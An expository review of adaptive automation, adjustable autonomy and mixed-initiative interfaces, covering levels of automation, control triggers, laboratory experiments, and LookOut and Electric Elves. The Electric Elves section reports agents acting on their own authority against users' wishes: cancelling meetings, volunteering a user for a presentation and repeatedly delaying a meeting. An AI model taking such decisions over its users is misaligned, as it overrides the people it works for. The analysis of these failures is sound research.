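# Adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction: changing who is in control during a task

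## What it means for control to change hands during a task

Adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction are ways of dividing work between people and machines that allow the division to change during a task. They developed in separate fields, namely human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), research on software agents, and interface design. Usually, by contrast, a designer decides beforehand which jobs belong to the person and which to the machine, and that division stays fixed throughout the task.

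An airliner's autopilot shows the problem with that practice. Flying involves lateral navigation, which keeps the aircraft on its course over the ground, and vertical navigation, which manages its height. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes how control of these two tasks shifts during an ordinary flight. Pilots usually do both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation. In the cruise they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take either one back. A fixed design in which the automation always did both tasks, one of them or neither would be impractical.

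A fixed allocation is a division of work between people and machines that a designer settles in advance and that does not change during the task. The best-known method for choosing one uses a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951, which sets out what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (fast, repetitive, precise work). Other designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, or automate wherever a machine costs less than a worker. Inagaki objects that designers using any of these methods decide who does what, but not when. Someone who outperforms the machine while fresh may not do so after long hours or under time pressure.

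Researchers describe such divisions by levels of automation, meaning how much of a task, or of one stage of it, the machine decides and performs. The classic ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed separate levels for four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for instance, detects a likely collision by itself, but its spoken advice to climb is only at level 4, because the pilot may disregard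 it and must fly the manoeuvre.

Any fixed level of automation can turn out to be too low or too high. If it is too low, a busy period can push workload, the demand that a task places on a person's attention and effort, past what anyone can manage. If it is too high, people can become bored, and Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, point out that boredom and monotony can themselves cause stress and worse performance. People who only monitor a process also find it hard to follow what the process is doing, and their manual skills fade. Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation*, list both among the chief concerns about static systems. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, suffers as a result. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future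 of automation*, calls the result the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when they must.

Experiments support this. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. A higher degree of automation (DOA) was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance once the automation failed. The "lumberjack effect" is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They concede that few of the studies tested real operators in complex, realistic settings.

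### Three fields, three questions

Adaptive automation is automation whose level or scope changes during the task, with the system starting at least some of the changes. The idea dates from 1974, when a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois was trying to put artificial intelligence into cockpits. The investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, who worked on the problem, began to ask why a task that either could do acceptably should belong strictly to one of them. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) reports that by 1996 Mark Scerbo was describing a form of automation in which the system and the pilot share control over changes in the automation's state. The question behind this work was when the machine should take on more of the workload so that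 the person can cope, and when it should give work back.

If only the person can make the change, the automation is adaptable. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, credit the distinction to a 1994 work by Oppermann. Usage is inconsistent, though. Bernabei and Costantino call a system "hybrid" when the authority to change the allocation can vary between person and machine, but use "adaptive automation" for everything that is not static. Vogl and colleagues class an autopilot as static because its level stays the same until the pilot intervenes. But the pilot on Inagaki's flight intervenes in every phase, so over the whole journey the automation looks adaptable.

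Researchers disagree about whether the machine should be able to start a change of control. Rouse argued that it will often have to, because a person who is busy enough to need help has little attention left to arrange it. Charles Billings and David Woods, in a 1994 passage quoted by Prinzel, saw self-adapting automation as "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need if they are to be responsible for the safety of a flight. Inagaki notes that automation at level 6 or above breaks the principle that a human operator has the final say, but describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft where breaking it seems sensible. The system first warns the pilot to pull up, and does nothing more if the pilot reacts hard enough. If the pilot does not react, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Requiring approval at that point would defeat the purpose, since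 the computer steps in only because the pilot has not responded.

Adjustable autonomy comes from research on software agents, and the machine starts out holding the decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, defines it as an entity varying its own autonomy by transferring decisions to others, typically from an agent to a human user. The paper calls whether and when to transfer arguably the fundamental research problem of the field. A person given a decision may take a long time to answer while other team members wait, a problem the cockpit literature discusses less. Scerri and colleagues designed the office agents called Electric Elves with that delay in mind.

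Mixed-initiative interaction is a part of interface design in which either the person or the system may take the next step, ask a question or hand over control. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a programme for it in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (1999) and built the scheduling assistant LookOut. He studied whether a program that can only guess what its user wants should act on the guess, ask about it or do nothing.

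In any of these fields, control can be traded or shared, a distinction Inagaki takes from Sheridan. When control is traded, one party at a time is responsible for a function, and the function passes back and forth, as navigation does between pilot and autopilot. When control is shared, both work on the same function at once. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system lightens the driver's work by adding a little torque to the steering, and a car that holds its speed while the driver steers splits driving into parts. A designer who chooses trading has to specify when control passes, to whom, and who decides.

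### What sets off a change

A trigger is the event or measurement that causes control to move. Control can also move without a designed trigger, and Inagaki gives an example of how badly that can go. Two pilots have prepared an automatic landing on one runway when a controller, because of strong winds, sends them to the opposite end. That end has no equipment for automatic landing and lies behind mountains, so the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure. The handover is not timed by any criterion of safety or workload, and the pilots take over when the work is hardest.

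The easiest trigger to build for a change of control is an event in the task. Aegis, a naval combat system, uses a small set of rules to determine how it operates in combat. In one mode the operator controls everything, in another the weapons process runs automatically but the operator must press the fire button, and in a third the ship defends itself without intervention because the operator may not have time to act. Event triggers don't require a model of the operator's mental state, but using an event as a proxy for workload is unreliable because the same event can overload one operator and have little effect on another.

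Measuring the operator's performance avoids that problem, because help arrives when this particular person starts making mistakes. But the help comes only after those mistakes, and Scerbo called such a system "entirely reactive". One remedy is to measure performance on a less important side task, where it may decline first. Inagaki cites an experiment by Kaber and Riley in which a decline on the side task served as an early warning and triggered help that benefited the main task.

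Physiological measurements, such as heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity (EEG), are continuous, so they provide data even when the operator is only watching a screen and performance data are scarce. Prinzel and co-workers used EEG patterns to regulate how engaged people were with a tracking task. The sensors can be expensive and over-sensitive to brief fluctuations, and not everybody wants to wear them. A deeper difficulty is that workload has many aspects, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* repeats an old warning that no single measure of it is likely to be of much use. Practice has also lagged well behind the proposals. Vogl and colleagues screened the aviation literature from 2014 to 2023 down to 133 papers and found that only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews or design papers that mentioned monitoring the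 operator's state as a possibility.

A system that uses a model of the person can in principle act before trouble starts, but good models of people are hard to build. One kind of model infers a pilot's intentions by comparing the pilot's actions with stored scripts. If an action fits no script, the model looks for a plan that would explain it, and if it finds none, it passes the action to an error monitor. Other kinds estimate whether two tasks compete for the same mental resources, as two spoken messages would.

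Lastly, the person can ask for a change in control. Feigh and colleagues describe this as the simplest and original method. It keeps authority with the person, as Billings and Woods wanted, but it takes time and attention that the person may not have, as Rouse pointed out. Fatigue makes the problem worse. In a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to.

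These triggers can be combined, and a complete design also needs a trigger for handing control back. Feigh and colleagues observe that researchers have concentrated on what should switch automation on and have written much less about how long it should stay on and what should switch it off. Aviation accidents that followed an unexpected autopilot disengagement suggest this gap is serious.

### Keeping the scale or dropping it

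People describe these approaches as alternatives to fixed levels of automation, which can mean two things. Many systems still use levels but can change level during a task. Aegis moves between set modes, and Prinzel reports a consensus that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9 of the ten-step scale. Other systems have no scale and decide how to handle each action as it comes up, which is the natural approach for an agent deciding whether to hand over one decision or a program deciding whether to ask one question. An observer could still assign levels to such a system afterwards, though nobody needed them to build it. For example, a program that waits for approval before one action, then takes the next without asking and reports it later, has gone from level 5 to level 7.

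Researchers dispute whether designers need levels of automation at all, and the debate peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Endsley's contribution defended levels in a modest form, which Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises as the view that the approach is useful but too narrow, and that level should be one variable in a wider model that also covers the interface and people's interaction with the automation. Kaber would start the concept phase of a design with levels, to find out which divisions of work are feasible, and bring in other methods later. Feigh and colleagues add that levels make it easy for designers to explain to one another how a new system is meant to work, although a level does not specify who is responsible for the outcome.

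In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning make the bluntest case against using such levels. They went back to the 18 studies in the meta-analysis and found only four whose participants were not students. In those four and their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators, most of the correlations between automation and performance, workload or situation awareness were zero. Among the nuclear operators, situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. They also quote a US Federal Aviation Administration working group on several airlines that had written levels into their policies as a simple hierarchy. The airlines dropped the hierarchy after some experience, because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer independently, in combinations that cannot be ranked from less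 to more automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied once the nuclear study had appeared in full. They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computerised procedures that were meant to be the automation kept working throughout, so the study never tested what happens when automation fails. The study also measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, rather than what the readings currently were. These are strong objections, but they don't supply the missing evidence from real workplaces, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open in those settings.

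The two camps are closer on design than their tone suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning think that levels may not survive beyond the conceptual stage of a design, which is where Kaber first places them. Sheridan, who originated the levels, seems to agree. Canellas and Haga (2020) cite his 2018 remark that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

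## Kaber and Endsley's radar experiment and later tests of adaptive automation

How much a machine should do, the subject of the dispute over levels, is a separate question from whether it helps to change that amount during a task. Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested both in one experiment, in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. According to them, nobody had yet studied how the two interact, or worked out systematically which levels an adaptive system should use and for how long at a time.

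### The radar experiment

The main task uses a display that looks like a radar screen. Boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline in the middle, and the person has to select and eliminate them before they reach it. Kaber and Endsley (1997) give the rules for an earlier experiment with the same kind of task in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Eliminating a box earns a reward, letting one reach the deadline brings a penalty, and a half-finished elimination earns nothing. There are always more boxes than anyone can clear, so the person needs a strategy.

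Participants also had to watch a gauge. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes a later version in which a pointer drifts out of a green range into a red one and the person presses keys to bring it back. Someone absorbed in the radar task will miss some of these deviations, so the gauge score roughly measures how much attention is left over from the main task.

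Thirty people took part, according to Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. The levels of automation came from a ten-step scale that Endsley and Kaber had devised, which differs from Sheridan and Verplank's. Their scale splits a task into four functions and assigns each to the person, the computer or both. The experiment used five of its levels, shown here with manual control for comparison.

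| Level | Monitoring the display | Working out options | Choosing an option | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | person | person | person | person |
| Batch processing | both | person | person | computer |
| Shared control | both | both | person | both |
| Blended decision making | both | both | both | computer |
| Supervisory control | both | computer | computer | computer |
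| Full automation | computer | computer | computer | computer |

In batch processing, the low level of automation, the person decides what to do about the boxes and the computer carries out those decisions. In supervisory control, the high level, the computer also makes the decisions and the person watches. The adaptive conditions alternated automation at one level with manual control, with the automation on for 20, 40 or 60% of the task time. Kaber and Endsley compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. They measured performance on both tasks, perceived workload and situation awareness. To measure situation awareness, they froze the simulation at random moments, hid the display and asked people what was going on.

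The level of automation largely determined both performance on the radar task, which was best at the low level, and situation awareness, which was best at the intermediate levels. People who understood the situation better neither cleared the boxes better nor reported a lighter workload. Johnson (2025) cites the experiment as showing that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness, which blurs the distinction Kaber and Endsley carefully drew between the two.

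The share of time under automation had little effect on either of those results, but it did affect perceived workload and how well people monitored the gauge. The longer the automation ran, the more attention people had to spare and the more pointer deviations they caught. Kaber and Endsley concluded that automated periods longer than those in earlier studies might be worthwhile.

The effects of the level of automation and the share of time spent under it were not "additive". The low level gave the best performance of any level, and the longest automated periods gave the best performance of any schedule, but performance at the low level was not best when the automated periods were longest. A designer therefore has to test the level and schedule together instead of choosing each from separate results.

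### What a timetable leaves untested

Control of the functions switched between the person and the computer on predetermined schedules, according to Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues' description of the dissertation version, so the computer did not respond to how the person was doing. This still counts as adaptive automation because the system started the changes, but someone with too many boxes to handle got help at the same moment as someone who was managing easily. The experiment therefore did not test whether a system can pick a good moment to step in.

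Kaber and Endsley also describe no condition that held an intermediate level of automation from start to finish. The only conditions without switching were fully manual control and full automation. (The dissertation mentions automation for 100% of the task time, but the fully automated condition would account for that.) The study therefore cannot show that switching in and out of an intermediate level is better than leaving it on, which is the comparison that matters most for the case against fixed allocation.

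The workload result also has a simpler explanation. Raising automation from 20% to 60% of the task time triples the amount a person receives, and one would expect that much extra help to lighten the load and improve the gauge score whether or not switching itself helps.

Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper gives some idea of what fixed levels can do. Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials, which together covered all ten levels. The level stayed the same except during simulated failures, when the students had to take over for a minute at a time. They dealt with the most boxes at the low levels, where the computer helped carry out decisions but left the strategy to them, and with fewer when the computer helped work out the strategy. This resembles the 2004 pattern but occurred without an adaptive schedule, so the advantage of low-level automation seems to come from the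 level itself. However, the students in the 1997 experiment had no gauge to watch, so comparing scores from the two experiments cannot replace the missing condition.

### Help for people who are falling behind

A better test would compare automation that uses evidence about the person with automation that ignores it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tried this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, using a simulated reconnaissance mission. Sixteen young adults each flew twelve five-minute missions, supervising an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. They had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found before the target vanished. They also decided what the ground vehicle should do when it stopped, and answered radio messages to their own call sign. Meanwhile, they watched a map on which an icon occasionally moved without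 warning, and had to press the space bar if they noticed.

People are bad at noticing such changes. In a preliminary experiment with another sixteen participants, they caught 35% of the icon moves when nothing else was flashing and 13% when a status bar flashed at the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the score as a running indicator of situation awareness and used it to trigger the automation. Halfway through each mission in the adaptive condition, after four icon moves, the software checked whether the participant had caught at least half. If not, it switched on a system that identified the aircraft's targets automatically for the rest of the mission. In the static condition the same system came on at the same point for everybody, and in the manual condition it never came on.

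These are the results for the second half of the missions, apart from workload, which participants rated once at the end of each mission.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |

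Both kinds of automation clearly beat manual control on the first three measures. Adaptive automation also beat static automation on all of them except the questions, where the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because each half-mission had room for only two. Parasuraman and colleagues report the improvement in noticing icon moves as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Their figures give an improvement of about 35%, or 15 percentage points, which is still large.

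It is much less clear that adaptation caused it. Almost everyone fell below the threshold. When the radio task was hard, the software switched the automation on for every participant. When it was easy, only three participants in the first round and one in the second went without automation. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people received the same help at the same point as in the static missions. Matching the amount of automation normally helps such a comparison isolate the effect of timing, but here the timing was also the same in nearly all missions.

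Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the benefit to adaptive automation's sensitivity to differences between people and between moments, but in those 60 missions that sensitivity did not change what help the participants received. The advantage of adaptive automation also did not differ reliably between the two workloads, though one might expect it to if it came from withholding unnecessary help. The results were the same when they excluded the participants who had received no help. Better-judged help is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap.

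They also report that adaptive automation reduced the differences between participants, because the 13 who got help in the first easy round caught up with the three who did not need it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants were sorted on only four icon moves, and people who do badly on a short test tend to do better on the next one anyway.

A cleaner way to isolate timing is to give two people the same switches between manual and automatic control, but let only one person control when the switches occur. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did this in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, with 40 students and a set of flight-like tasks. For half of the students, a computer compared fast and slow rhythms in their EEG, updated the result every two seconds, and used it to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic. Each of the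 other students was yoked to one of these students and got exactly the same schedule of switches, regardless of their own EEG.

If timing matters, the yoked students should have done worse, but the two groups' performance did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. The one benefit of the brain-based system was better situation awareness among people who scored high on a measure of complacency towards automation. Earlier experiments with the same EEG index had found better tracking, so the null result does not rule out a benefit. Still, it suggests that much of what people gain from adaptive automation could come from having some automation part of the time.

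The case for adaptive automation is stronger where a fixed system would give people help they don't need. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and others in which experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated arrivals. A computer that predicted conflicts and proposed ways to avoid them was either off, always on, or on only in heavy traffic. The controllers' mental workload rose least when it was on only in heavy traffic, even though they had less automation than when it was always on. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues also cite four studies from the mid-1990s as evidence that adaptive automation improves monitoring and tracking compared with static automation. This is respectable evidence for simple tasks, and the controllers at least were professionals. But a system that responds to traffic does not need to measure the controller's state of mind.

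### The costs of switching

Even when a switch in control helps, the person must notice that the division of work has changed, stop one task and start another, possibly in the middle of a plan. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) identifies these demands as the reason cycling between manual and automatic control is a problematic strategy in the long run.

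Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, looked for such effects in three experiments with 40 participants each, and found that workload stayed raised for a time after a task passed between manual and automatic control. Rowan used the experiments to validate computer models of the operator's workload, and concluded that both such models and system designers need to allow for the extra load after a switch. A model that only adds up the demands of the person's current tasks will leave out this extra load and so underestimate the workload of frequent switching. If workload triggers the switches, the extra load from one switch could also help to trigger another.

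Switching control does not always do visible harm. In the 2002 experiment by Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 40 students cleared simulated aircraft for landing while watching the gauge. Four groups had adaptive automation and a fifth worked manually throughout. When a student's gauge score fell one standard deviation below their average in training, the computer took over part of the main task. When the score rose to one standard deviation above that average, the computer gave that part back. It gave no warning of either change. In the second trial, students whose automation carried out the second step of each clearance did better, even during their manual minutes, than students who had no automation. Any harm from taking back control was evidently smaller than the benefit of whatever they had learned or whatever effort they had saved.

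But the same experiment shows that a sensible trigger can fail when the automation gives little help. One group's automation was a table listing every aircraft's type, speed, distance and risk of collision. This gave the students more to read and think about, and they did worse on the gauge with the table than without it. Students who were struggling with the gauge got the table, and they returned to manual control only if their score rose far enough, which the table made less likely. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to changes in the automation of searching and acting than to changes in the automation of analysis and decisions.

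In *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, Taylor (2012) reported a worse case. Participants drove a simulated unmanned vehicle along a route while looking out for threats and watching a map for changes. Taylor designed this combination to place heavy demands on vision. One aid beeped to reduce the visual load, and the other took over the driving. Taylor compared constant versions of each aid with versions that adapted to the current demands of the task.

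Adapting the driving aid raised workload and lowered performance compared with leaving it alone. Adapting the beep lowered both workload and performance. Taylor's explanation for the driving aid in general is that it disengaged people from the task and left them in much the same state as someone on a long watch. Their overload didn't come from driving. An adaptive system can detect the right moment to help and still take over the wrong task, in which case the switch itself burdens the person and brings little benefit.

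Taylor's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptive automation generally fixes the faults of fixed automation. They fit better with the radar experiment, where the kind of work the computer did affected performance more than how long the computer worked.

### Imposing a change or suggesting it

If switches disrupt people's work, letting people refuse them may help. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 40 people, an air traffic task and a gauge whose readings again triggered the changes. Participants with automation did one trial in which the computer imposed each change and another in which it only suggested changes. Clamann expected suggestions to cause trouble when the automation handled analysis or decisions, because people would have to consider each suggestion on top of an already demanding mental task.

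During automated periods, people performed significantly better on the main task when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it, and there was no sign that the kind of automation altered this. This partly answers Rouse's worry that a busy person has no attention left for arranging help, since answering a suggestion apparently did not take enough attention to cancel the benefit.

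In this comparison, however, automated periods under suggestion happened only when the person had agreed to them. People may have accepted help at convenient moments and declined it at awkward ones, which would raise their scores during automation without making the automation any more useful. A designer might want people to use suggestions this way, but finding out whether suggestion improves the job as a whole would require counting the periods when people declined as well.

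Rouse's concern about making the person do all the arranging does have some support. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues replaced the EEG trigger with a button that automated the tracking task for ten seconds. Each person with the button again had a yoked partner who received the same switches but had no control over them. The people with the button did worse on a resource management task and reported a higher workload than their partners. Those who pressed it most often also tracked worse and reported more workload, although they may have pressed it often because they were already in difficulty.

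The first of these results is fairly persuasive because the yoked design gave both groups the same amount of automation at the same times, so they differed in whether they had to decide when to use it. A suggestion from the computer removes most of that work, because the person no longer has to keep checking whether it is time to switch, but they still make the final decision. No experiment here compared all three arrangements on the same task, so this is an inference from two separate studies. The approach also depends on someone being there to answer. Clamann's participants were in a laboratory with the task in front of them, and a suggestion transfers control much more slowly when the person is away from the screen.

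## LookOut and Electric Elves: calculating when to act, ask or hand over

A suggestion interrupts people even when they are at the screen to answer it, so a system that makes suggestions needs a way to judge when one is worth the interruption. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed using decision theory to do this. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

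When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want their calendar or a new appointment. If it acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from examples. The developers first trained it on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another example.

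Horvitz drew up twelve principles for programs of this kind, several of which concern whether the program should act at all. The service should be clearly better than doing the job by hand. The program should take into account uncertainty about the user's goal, what the user is focusing on, and the benefits and drawbacks of acting. It should ask the user a question when the answer would resolve an important uncertainty.

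Other principles limit the damage from wrong guesses, which Horvitz considered inevitable. Users should be able to start the service, dismiss it or correct its results with little effort, and the program should attempt less when it is less sure. For example, when LookOut could not find an exact time in a message, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Under the remaining principles, a program should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning. In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, though it stayed longer if the user said "hmm".

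### Two thresholds

LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Write G for the user's goal of scheduling something, and p for the probability that the user has this goal, given the evidence in the message. A stands for acting, D for asking (dialogue) and ¬ for "not", so u(A,¬G) is the value of acting when the user does not have the goal. The three options are then worth:

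- acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)
- asking: p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the program chooses the option whose line is highest at its current estimate. The following example uses invented values.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
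| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With these values, acting is worth p, asking 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing 0.9 − 0.7p. The program chooses the option with the highest value, so it does nothing when p is below 0.25, asks when p is between 0.25 and about 0.78, and acts when p is higher. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.55 and acting 0.5. If the program could not ask, it would act whenever p was above about 0.53.

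If a needless question is worth only 0.5 because the user is busy, the range for asking shrinks to 0.40–0.71. If a needless question were worth less than 0.225, asking would never be the best option.

The upper threshold has fallen too, so the program now acts on weaker evidence because the user is busy. That looks wrong, and it results from changing only one number. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is busy with another task, and accounting for this would raise the threshold again. If a designer updated the penalty for questions but not the penalty for mistakes, the program would interrupt busy people with actions they didn't want.

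LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgement about values. If the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, a user who sets the threshold at 0.9 treats an unwanted action as nine times as harmful as a wanted one is helpful.

The evidence for LookOut is limited. Horvitz collected timing data from several users and found that they spent longer on longer messages before they were ready for help, though the extra time levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers of help. But he reports no test of the whole system against Outlook alone, or against a version that always asked. LookOut's best-known public appearance was in a 1998 television commercial, which Microsoft describes on its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

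*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same kind of calculation more directly. Language-model agents weighed the expected gain from asking a question against the effort it would require from the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds. Its advantage reached 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high, but that score depends on the penalty the researchers chose.

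Finding the right values is harder outside an experiment. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) applies expected utility to programming assistants, where the ideal measure would be how much a suggestion changes the time needed to write the code. That was not feasible to compute, so the method uses how likely the programmer is to accept the suggestion and how long it takes to generate. On recorded data from 535 programmers, the method would have raised the acceptance rate by 7.2%, but this does not show that it would have saved them time.

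### When nobody answers

Horvitz's equations don't account for a user who doesn't answer. When this happened, LookOut's animated character gave up, which did little harm because the user could still click an icon to get help. Giving up does much more harm when colleagues are already waiting in a meeting room. Scerri and colleagues criticised LookOut and similar systems on this point, arguing that a single choice between acting and asking fails once other people depend on the answer.

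They had learned this from Electric Elves, a system for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how an agent tracked its user's location using calendar entries, computer activity and a GPS device. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, the agent messaged their phone or handheld computer to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. The agents also ordered lunch and ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings.

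In the first version, each agent learned two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules, from its user's earlier answers. One predicted what the user would choose and the other whether the user would want the agent to ask. When the second tree called for a question, the agent asked and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees wasted their time. The developers added a limit of five minutes, after which the agent acted on its own prediction. Scerri and colleagues list four failures that followed:

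- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

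The weekly meeting and the unwanted presentation are stronger evidence against the single choice than the other failures, because in both cases the agent was right to ask but had no sensible plan for getting no reply. Horvitz's method might well have prevented the mistake with the director's meeting, because a very low value for a wrongly cancelled meeting sets a very high threshold for cancelling. The 50 delays happened because the agent evaluated each delay separately, without counting the accumulating nuisance to everyone else.

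### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handing a decision over, waiting, gaining more time and taking the decision back. An agent might ask its user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, ask again and finally decide itself. To compare such plans, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting would harm the team, and how much disruption gaining more time would cause.

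For the plan "ask, then decide at time T if there is no reply", the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_agent(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. The first term covers replies that arrive in time. The second is the value of the agent's own decision, multiplied by the probability that it has to make one.

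In an invented example that can be worked out without integrals, the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. The decision is due in five minutes, the user has a 50% chance of replying by then, and a late decision is worth 4 less.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then act if there is no reply | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 4) | 4 |
| Ask, postpone once at a cost of 1, ask again, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) | 6.5 |

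In the last plan, postponing gives the agent five more minutes for another round of asking and then acting, which is worth 4. The penalty for postponing applies only if the first question goes unanswered.

How much the postponement helps depends on the chance of a reply. If that chance were 5% in each round, the postponement would lower the value of the plan by 0.38, because the user would probably not answer the second question either. At 95%, it would add only 0.52, because the agent would seldom need to postpone. Scerri and colleagues also found that buying time was most useful in their model when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

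The example also shows how an agent could delay a meeting 50 times. Without a reply, the agent can decide late, which is worth −2, or postpone again and start another round worth at least 4. Postponing is therefore better whenever the penalty for it is less than 6. If the penalty stays at 1, the agent will keep postponing until the user answers. Electric Elves prevented this by increasing the penalty with each repeated delay and ruling out a fourth.

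On this account, an agent should take a decision back when the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the harm from waiting does not accelerate and a reply stays equally likely from one moment to the next, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. In simulations with randomly generated decision-makers, the best plan involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. But when waiting did almost no harm, the best plan was usually to give the decision to whoever was best at it and wait.

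The agents chose their plans with a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action for every situation by looking ahead to what might follow. The version for meetings distinguished 2,800 situations by factors such as the time, the user's location and how often the agent had already moved the meeting. In one of the resulting policies, described by Chalupsky and colleagues, the agent asks what to do if the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. At the starting time it keeps waiting, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

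Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of simple plans in typical cases. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely −277. Most of the gain evidently came from the agent being able to take the decision back from the user. Adding a postponement after the question raised the score only to 42.05, and lowered it in the other five cases. The working agents often postponed meetings, but usually before asking, to let the situation become clearer, and the simple calculation left that out.

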